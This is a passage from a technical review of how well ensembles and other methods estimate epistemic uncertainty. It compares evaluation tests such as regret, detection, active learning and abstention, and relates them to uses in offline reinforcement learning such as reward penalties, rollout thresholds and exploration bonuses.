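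To find out which case applies, researchers would have to measure disagreement and error on the same inputs at each network size, including inputs unlike the training data, and subtract the part of the error that comes from noise. If disagreement and the remaining error fell in proportion, the lower estimate would be justified. Repeating Lu and colleagues' test on exploited dynamics models with networks of several widths could provide this measurement, since a simulator supplies the true next state.

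The width experiments did not do this. Fellaji and Pennerath found that larger networks were somewhat more accurate, which partly supports the favourable reading. In Kirsch's table, the share of misclassified digits fell from 2% to 1.5%, much less than the uncertainty did. But counting mistakes is a crude measure of error, because a classifier can give better probabilities without changing its answers. For the pictures of clothing, nobody can measure the error, because no digit is a correct label for them.

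### Graph networks that learn the same function

Graph neural networks make predictions about connected things, such as the junctions of a road network or the atoms of a molecule. The most common kind repeatedly combines each point's features with those of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained ensembles of five such networks and found that the members made nearly the same predictions on all eight datasets.

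In earlier work on images, ensembles typically raised the probability given to the correct answers by about 20% compared with a single network. The graph ensembles raised it by less than 1% on classification tasks and typically by about 5% on regression tasks. Most of the gain in regression came from averaging the predictions. On two of the three main regression datasets, combining the averaged prediction with the variance from one randomly chosen network worked about as well as using the whole ensemble.

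A task in which the networks filled in missing traffic speeds on a road map shows that this agreement can be a mistake. In the next table, a lower log loss means that a method gave more probability to the true speeds. The loss rises sharply when a method is confident and wrong.

| Method | Log loss | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
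| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the road map | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant prediction, but it was so overconfident that its log loss was much worse. The Bayesian network made errors of about the same size as the ensemble but had a far lower log loss. The ensemble's accuracy therefore cannot justify its low uncertainty on this task.

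For two datasets, Vieira and colleagues also tested on parts of the graph that were connected differently from the training data. On one, the share of variation the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%. The ensemble's advantage over a single network stayed below 3%, even where the errors were larger.

Their explanation is that combining information between neighbours makes the predictions smooth across the graph. Suppose three junctions lie in a row, and the data give a value of 0 at both ends. If a network predicts x in the middle, the squared differences between neighbours add up to 2x². If this sum is at most 0.5 on average across trained networks, the average x² is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation of their predictions for the middle junction is at most 0.5. This limit does not apply to networks that ignore the road map.

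Vieira and colleagues prove a general version of this bound. It allows more disagreement where the training points are poorly connected to the rest of the graph, or where the correct values change sharply between neighbours. The ensemble gained most, about 14%, on a dataset with such sharp changes. The bound does not cover how training proceeds, so it cannot explain why the Bayesian network did so much better on the road map.

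### Ensembles that share weights

Weight sharing, which Ghasemipour and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues tried for critics, changes the estimate more directly. In a Batch Ensemble, the members share weight matrices but each has its own rescaling vectors. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared a Batch Ensemble with a deep ensemble and a single network of the same architecture, all trained on CIFAR-10.

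| Test | Single network | Batch Ensemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary photographs | 94.1% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Disagreement, ordinary photographs | – | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Accuracy, heavily corrupted photographs | 55.8% | 54.7% | 57.5% |
| Disagreement, heavily corrupted photographs | – | 0.008 | 0.176 |
| Disagreement, house numbers | – | 0.010 | 0.277 |

This is close to the measurement missing from the width experiments, because each method was tested on the same images and the first two sets have correct answers. The Batch Ensemble made slightly more mistakes than the deep ensemble, but the disagreement among its members was about 20 times smaller. Its error rate rose from 6% to 45% on the corrupted photographs, yet its members still barely disagreed. In a smaller test on MNIST, its members' weights were almost identical after training.

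Wen, Tran and Ba, who invented the method, had reported in 2020 that it was competitive with deep ensembles in both accuracy and uncertainty. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. The 2020 tests used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data, compared with 75 in the new study. Wen, Tran and Ba did not report disagreement, so the larger networks could account for much of the benefit.

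Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached a more favourable conclusion on tabular and time-series data, finding that BatchEnsemble generally matched a deep ensemble and did better than dropout. In one test, they trained small networks to predict Californian house prices and left districts with extreme values of two important features out of the training data. The table compares each method's average predicted variance on the shifted test set with its average squared error, calculated here from the approximate errors they report.

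| Method | Squared error | Predicted variance | Part due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Ensemble | 0.03 | 0.111 | 0.073 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.03 | 0.417 | 0.386 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.29 | 0.226 | 0.176 |
| Single network | 0.29 | 0.044 | 0 |

The Batch Ensemble's members again disagreed much less than the deep ensemble's, but here its lower uncertainty estimate was closer to the real error. The deep ensemble's average variance was about 13 times its squared error. A few extreme districts could dominate these averages, and the deep ensemble still had a slightly better log loss. Even so, a designer cannot assume that the method with more disagreement gives the more accurate uncertainty estimate.

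Blørstad and colleagues suspect that image networks make it harder for the members to differ because these networks already reuse the same weights across the image. They concede that this does not explain the MNIST result, which came from an ordinary network. Layer size may also matter. In a layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs, like those in their networks, a member's own rescaling vectors contain 64 numbers, about 6% as many as the shared matrix. In a layer with 512 of each, the figure is 0.4%.

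### A single dynamics model against an ensemble

An ordinary dynamics model predicts all the variables of the next state at once and treats their noise as independent. An autoregressive model predicts them one at a time, using earlier predictions as inputs for later ones. For example, if a robot's state includes the sine and cosine of a joint angle, a sine of 0.6 means the cosine must be 0.8 or −0.8. An autoregressive model can learn this relationship, while a model with independent noise may produce pairs that no angle could have.

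Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*, trained single autoregressive models and neural ensembles on the four D4RL datasets for Hopper and used them in MOPO. For the single models, they used the model's own predicted noise as the penalty. For the ensemble, they chose the best of three penalties.

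| Hopper dataset | Autoregressive model | Ordinary single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.3 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Medium | 67.0 | 33.1 | 14.1 |
| Medium-replay | 70.6 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
| Medium-expert | 64.2 | Not tested | 32.1 |

The autoregressive model also had the best-calibrated one-step predictions. On the medium data, its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by at most about 6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the ensemble, which overestimated its errors. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member's predicted noise already matched its error, so adding the disagreement between members made the total uncertainty too large.

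A single model can do this on Hopper because the simulator is deterministic, so the predicted noise reflects only the model's own errors. On the slippery ramp, the predicted noise would also include the randomness of the slips. The calibration test used held-out data from the same dataset, so it does not show that the predicted noise rises at unfamiliar states and actions.

The autoregressive model's advantage did not hold consistently over longer rollouts. On the random data, it explained only 50% of the variation in the state ten steps ahead, compared with 94% for the ensemble. It did better than the ensemble on the medium and medium-replay data.

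The scores come from three runs on one robot, and on two datasets the 90% confidence intervals for the autoregressive model extend about 20 points either way. Lu and colleagues' tuned ensembles scored higher than the autoregressive model on all three datasets where that model had led. The comparison is inexact because the tuning and dataset versions differed, but it suggests that the ensemble in this study was weak. Still, the results show that designers can't assume an ensemble will give a better penalty than a single network.

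### World models with an internal state

World models that learn from camera images usually compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how this state will change. Training several complete world models takes a lot of computation. It can also be unstable, according to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), because the latent states they have to predict keep changing during training. The paper's method instead trains a separate ensemble of small networks to predict the next latent state, and uses their disagreement to estimate the world model's uncertainty.

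*Simulus* (2025) shares even more, using a world model with a single main network and four small output networks that each predict the next observation. Disagreement among the four predictions guides exploration. In both designs, the small networks depend on features from the same large network. If that network represents an unfamiliar scene like a familiar one, all the small networks receive misleading inputs and may agree on a wrong prediction.

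Disagreement about the next latent state can also become a poor measure of the error of a whole rollout. *Biased Dreams* (2026) found this in recurrent state-space models, a common type of world model that carries a memory from step to step. In long rollouts, the ensemble's disagreement stopped tracking the growing difference between the simulated trajectory and reality, and the model overestimated the reward. This could happen if a rollout drifts into a familiar situation that the real robot would never have reached. The networks can then agree on the next step and predict it correctly, even though the trajectory has already diverged from the real one.

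*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested ensemble disagreement in a follow-up to the Robotic World Model, a learned dynamics model for robots. For one-step predictions, disagreement rose with error for 23 of the 45 state variables, about as many as expected by chance. The test used only four independent trajectories, so it cannot rule out a useful relationship.

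## Why different tests rank the same methods differently

Lu and colleagues could compare their penalties with the model's true errors because a simulator supplies the true next state. Ordinary data do not allow this comparison, because they record only one outcome for each moment. Suppose a model gives the aisle an 80% chance of being clear, and the robot finds it blocked. The true chance may have been 80%, as predicted, or it may have been 10%, and nobody can tell which from that one outcome. An epistemic estimate is supposed to indicate the gap between the predicted and the true chance, but ordinary data never show that gap.

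Researchers therefore use stand-in tests. Some check whether the uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar inputs, helps to choose which examples to label, or lets a model make fewer mistakes by abstaining when it is uncertain. Others score predictions on data that differ from the training data. Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this last kind in 2019. As Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, deep ensembles consistently beat the other methods as the data shifted further, and researchers now widely accept the rankings from such benchmarks. This probably helped to make ensembles the default choice. But the comparison tested total predictive uncertainty, so it did not show that ensembles estimate the epistemic part best.

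### Regret as a formal target

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, test epistemic estimates against regret. For an input x, they define

T(x) = expected loss of the model's prediction

A(x) = expected loss of the best possible prediction

E(x) = T(x) − A(x)

where the expectations are over the outcomes that could really occur at x. T is the total risk, A is the part due to chance, and E is the regret. Suppose the robot's next position is 1.2 metres on average, with a noise variance of 0.1, and the model predicts 1.4. Under squared error, T is 0.1 + 0.2² = 0.14 and A is 0.1, so the regret is 0.04.

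Regret is a fair target for ensemble disagreement, which approximates the variance of the predicted means. For a Bayesian learner with the right type of model, that variance equals the squared-error regret averaged over the posterior.

The regret also depends on the loss. If the aisle is clear 90% of the time and the model predicts 55%, the regret is 0.29 under the log loss. It is 0.245 under the Brier loss, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. If the loss only counts wrong guesses, the regret is zero, because a 55% prediction still makes "clear" the best guess.

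### What each test rewards

For each test, Paplhám and colleagues worked out which score would do best if everything about the world were known:

- For detecting unfamiliar inputs, it is a density ratio: how common the input is in the unfamiliar set, divided by how common it is in the training data. The model's predictions play no part in it.
- For active learning, in which a learner chooses examples for people to label, it is the expected fall in the model's average loss after retraining with the new label. A second version of the task rewards the label that is expected to reveal most about the model's parameters.
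- For abstention, it is the total risk T.
- For the regret test, it is E.

Suppose the warehouse has four kinds of place, and one more label at a place would remove a tenth of the regret there without changing the regret elsewhere. The unfamiliar set consists of the places the robot will visit once it is deployed.

| Place | Share of training data | Share of use | A | E | T | Density ratio | Benefit of a label |
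|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery ramp | 40% | 40% | 9 | 1 | **10** | 1 | 0.04 |
| New corridor | 1% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | **20** | 0 |
| Shelf corner | 58% | 39% | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.7 | **0.12** |
| Storeroom | 1% | 1% | 1 | **6** | 7 | 1 | 0.006 |

The abstention test picks out the ramp, where the outcome is mostly chance. The detection test picks out the corridor, although the model predicts perfectly there. The active learning test picks out the shelf corner because the robot goes there often, and the regret test picks out the storeroom because the model is most wrong there. A method with perfect estimates of E would come first in the regret test but might not come first in the other three.

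Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem that shows the same conflict. One region has a rapidly oscillating curve with little noise, another has almost no training data, and a third has a lot of noise. They fitted a model to 50 points. Because they knew the true curve, the noise and the densities, they could calculate every ideal score exactly, and they used each score to select 20% of the inputs. Abstention and regret shared about 41% of their selected inputs. Abstention shared at most about 2% with any other task, and no remaining pair shared more than about 52%. Poor estimation cannot explain these differences, because the scores were exact.

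### Fourteen methods on images with many labels

To measure regret on real data, Paplhám and colleagues used images that many people had labelled. CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. If 45 people see a cat and five see a dog, the benchmark uses 90% as the true probability of a cat. The researchers also used DCIC, eight image collections that include plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL, a set of faces with several guesses of each person's age.

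The regret test sorts the images by a method's epistemic estimate, discards the most uncertain ones, and averages the true regret of the rest. It repeats this for every share of images kept, and the result is rescaled so that a perfect order scores 0 and a random order scores 1. The table gives the rank correlations between the methods' ranking in this test and their rankings in other tests. The DCIC figures are medians that exclude three datasets with unstable rankings.

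| Regret ranking compared with | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regret test with another random seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Detecting similar but unfamiliar images | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| Detecting very different images | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Abstention | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The methods' ranking on CIFAR-10H barely changed with the seed, but it had almost no relation to their ranking on a different test. Individual methods moved many places between tests. SWAG fits a normal distribution to snapshots of one network's weights from late in training, and DDU measures how common an input's internal features are in the training data.

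| Method | Detection, similar images | Active learning | Abstention | Regret | Regret without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| DDU | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Batch Ensemble | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, rate 0.1 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| SWAG | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The deep ensemble came first in two of the stand-in tests but only eighth at ordering its own regret. The last column is a reason not to give that eighth place much weight. Rescaling removes the size of a method's errors, so the evidential network came first for sorting its errors well even though its remaining regret was the largest. Rankings also depend on the loss. On CIFAR-10H, regret rankings under two different losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44.

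Active learning is a poor test of regret estimates, because even a perfect estimate can do badly at it. Paplhám and colleagues used annotators' labels to calculate the learner's true regret, then let the learner choose labels by it. On DCIC, this did about as well as choosing at random or worse, though it helped on APPA-REAL. Choosing by standard scores, such as the entropy of the model's prediction, generally worked better. Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. Their result is therefore weak evidence that disagreement estimates a reward model's errors badly.

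Abstention agreed with regret on CIFAR-10H because the true T and the true E put the images in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99, so a score that sorted one sorted the other. Training networks on all the annotators' labels instead of one label per image made chance a larger share of the remaining risk, and on one tree dataset the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.25. T and E also agree in a deterministic simulator, where A is zero.

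All of this evidence comes from images, with one network architecture per dataset and three to five seeds. The true probabilities are estimates from 50 labels, so a true 90% can easily come out as 86% or 94%. The sample of 14 methods is also small. If the methods were a random selection of all possible methods, a correlation of 0.18 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65. Agreement with active learning is low on all three data sources, so that result is more convincing than the one for detection, where agreement ranges from almost none to moderate.

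### When the two estimates rise and fall together

Mucsányi and colleagues made a different criticism in 2024. According to Paplhám and colleagues, the 2024 paper reported rank correlations of at least 0.78 between methods' aleatoric and epistemic estimates on standard benchmarks, and concluded that the methods fail to separate the two. An agent penalised for its epistemic estimate would then also be penalised for ordinary randomness.

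A high correlation is not always a failure, because the true quantities can be correlated too. On CIFAR-10H, the true A and E have a rank correlation of 0.87. Paplhám and colleagues therefore measure how useful the two estimates are together. They prove that, for any limits on the risk and the regret of the inputs a model accepts, the best rule is to accept an input when

(1 − w)A + wE

is below a threshold, for some w between ½ and 1. At w = ½ this is the abstention rule, and at w = 1 it is the regret rule. In the warehouse, the ramp scores 5 and the storeroom 3.5 at w = ½, so the rule rejects the ramp first. At w = 1 they score 1 and 6, and the order reverses at about w = 0.62.

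The evidential network's two estimates had a correlation of 0.999 on CIFAR-10H, yet the network came closest to the best achievable trade-offs. Another method, NatPN, had a correlation of −0.63 and ordered the regret worse than chance. The correlation alone is therefore a bad guide to how well a method performs. But Mucsányi and colleagues' underlying worry still holds, because on the two datasets where T and E clearly differed, combining a method's two estimates brought it a median of only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than using the better one alone.

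### Bias that the spread leaves out

Disagreement can also miss regret entirely. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, split a model's expected squared error into four parts:

noise + bias² + variance from the data + variance from training randomness

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a network's predictions over every dataset and random seed the designer might have used. Even a network flexible enough to fit the true function has bias, because training on limited data requires regularisation, which tends to smooth the predictions.

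Suppose the true average at some input is 5, the noise variance is 0.1, and every network in an ensemble predicts about 3. The disagreement is near zero, while each network's predicted noise variance moves towards the typical squared error, 0.1 + 2² = 4.1, so the ensemble's bias is counted as noise. Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern when they fitted a deep ensemble to a curve. On a stretch that was hard to learn, the aleatoric estimate was too high and the epistemic one too low. This may be one reason why MOPO's penalty on predicted noise performed so well compared with penalties on disagreement in deterministic simulators.

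The ensemble also underestimated the total variance, because its estimate reflects only training randomness. Jiménez and colleagues measured the total by training 200 networks, ten on each of 20 fresh datasets. The bootstrap, which Jain and Bates relied on, underestimated it too. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. This is unfavourable for penalties, because MOPO's guarantee needs an upper bound on the error.

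A reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026), accepts that a model's spread cannot encode its bias under a condition it calls epistemic calibration. But it argues that a model meeting this condition can be trusted locally. This would help an offline agent only if its designer could show that the condition holds for actions missing from the data.

### Rankings that change with the amount of data

Conditions can change a ranking even when the test stays the same. Zhan and colleagues trained six methods on between 30 and 500 examples from five regression datasets, drawing 50 random training sets of each size. They scored each predictive distribution with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the distribution is from the observed outcome. They estimated the probability that dropout is better on average than a deep ensemble.

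| Dataset | Training examples | Probability that dropout is better |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 30 | 0.014 |
| Synthetic | 50 | 1.000 |
| Energy | 50 | 1.000 |
| Energy | 200 | 0.019 |
| Concrete | 200 | 0.450 |

These probabilities use all 50 training sets, but a designer usually has only one. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, dropout averaged 0.192 and the ensemble 0.206 (lower is better). Their standard deviations across training sets were 0.015 and 0.017. If the two scores varied independently, the ensemble would score better than dropout in about a quarter of comparisons that used a single training set.

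Offline datasets for robots usually contain far more than 500 transitions, though a few, like the human demonstrations in Adroit, cover only a narrow range of states and actions. Zhan and colleagues also scored the whole predictive distribution, so the reversals they found do not show that the epistemic estimates changed rank.

### Averaging regret over the plausible truths

In August 2026, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, reported much steadier rankings. They kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generated the outcomes themselves, by drawing a random function from a known prior and adding known noise. Because they knew the prior, they could work out which functions remained plausible after the training data. Their target is the model's regret averaged over those functions. Under squared error,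 it equals

variance of the plausible values + (their average − the model's prediction)²

Suppose the data leave two equally plausible values at some input, 2 and 6, and the model predicts 6. The average is 4 and the variance is 4, so the target is 4 + (4 − 6)² = 8. If the true value is 6, the regret defined by Paplhám and colleagues is zero. Wizgall and colleagues object that the model was lucky, since its data could not have shown that the value was 6.

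Their version is also the most that any estimator can provide. Even a perfect estimate would track the actual error only loosely. If the plausible values are normally distributed around the prediction, the squared error is less than a tenth of its expected value about a quarter of the time. Some of the weak correlations between penalties and errors are therefore unavoidable.

Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on 312 tasks, using three kinds of prior, four kinds of noise and two levels of data coverage. The methods' rank correlations with the epistemic target ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The best two methods, VLGP and SNGP-Het, both rely on Gaussian processes. Every method's estimates followed the variance of the plausible values more closely than the full target, which supports Jiménez and colleagues' point that the estimates leave out bias.

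Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings and is 1 when they are all identical. For the epistemic target, W was at least 0.81 across priors, noise and coverage, and 0.78 across datasets. W depends on how many rankings are compared, but it can be converted to the average rank correlation between pairs of rankings, which is about 0.7 for the three priors and 0.76 for the 13 datasets. This is good agreement, but well short of identical rankings.

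This is consistent with Paplhám and colleagues' results, because they varied the criterion, which Wizgall and colleagues kept fixed while varying the conditions. Paplhám and colleagues' rankings were also steady when only the seed changed. Zhan and colleagues' reversals are compatible with a high W too, because the two methods involved had similar scores. Swapping two neighbours in a list of 17 gives a ranking that still has a correlation of 0.998 with the original.

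As a second criterion, Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and tested whether the epistemic estimates could pick out red ones. Red wines lie so far from white ones in their measured properties that distance alone almost separates them. The resulting ranking agreed well with the one from the main benchmark, with a W of 0.89, or a rank correlation of 0.78. When the researchers compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, W fell to between 0.49 and 0.64, where 0.5 means no relationship between two rankings. The deep ensemble rose from sixth place to first, while VLGP's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.979 to 0.534, little better than guessing.

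How well a method detects unfamiliar inputs depends on what makes them unfamiliar, so detection is more than one test. This may be why detection results agreed moderately with regret on faces but hardly at all on CIFAR-10H. Wizgall and colleagues' evidence covers only regression on tabular data, and their target depends on priors they chose.

### Matching the test to the use

None of these studies trained a reinforcement learning agent, so the matches between tests and uses given here are inferences from the definitions.

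A reward penalty should do well on the regret test, because MOPO's bound concerns the current model's error at each state and action, excluding error due to chance. A penalty that did well at detection would lower the robot's reward for using the new corridor, where its model is accurate, and one that did well at abstention would lower its reward on the ramp. Lu and colleagues' True Model-Based test is in effect a regret test, since in a deterministic simulator the squared distance to the true next state is the regret. It also uses the right inputs, because they come from policies that exploited the model.

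The standard regret score depends only on the order of the uncertainty estimates, but a penalty also depends on their sizes. A test for penalties should therefore check the sizes too, and ideally measure errors by their effect on value. In a comparable test for reward models, many people would judge the same pairs of answers, including answers from a policy trained against the reward model.

A rollout threshold fits the regret test more closely, because the test rewards exactly this rule of continuing while the regret is below a limit. Once the designer has set the limit from the data, only the order matters. But the test treats inputs one at a time, while errors add up along a rollout. The designer would therefore have to compare the uncertainty with the accumulated error, as Ni and colleagues did on HalfCheetah.

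An exploration bonus is closer to active learning, because the agent is choosing which data to collect. The match is imperfect, since an active learner can request a label for any example in its pool, while a robot has to travel to the place it wants to learn about. Better predictions also help the agent only if they lead to more reward. Regret is the wrong target for a bonus wherever the network is too simple to learn the dynamics, because more data would not reduce the error there. The bonus would never fade, and the agent would keep going back.
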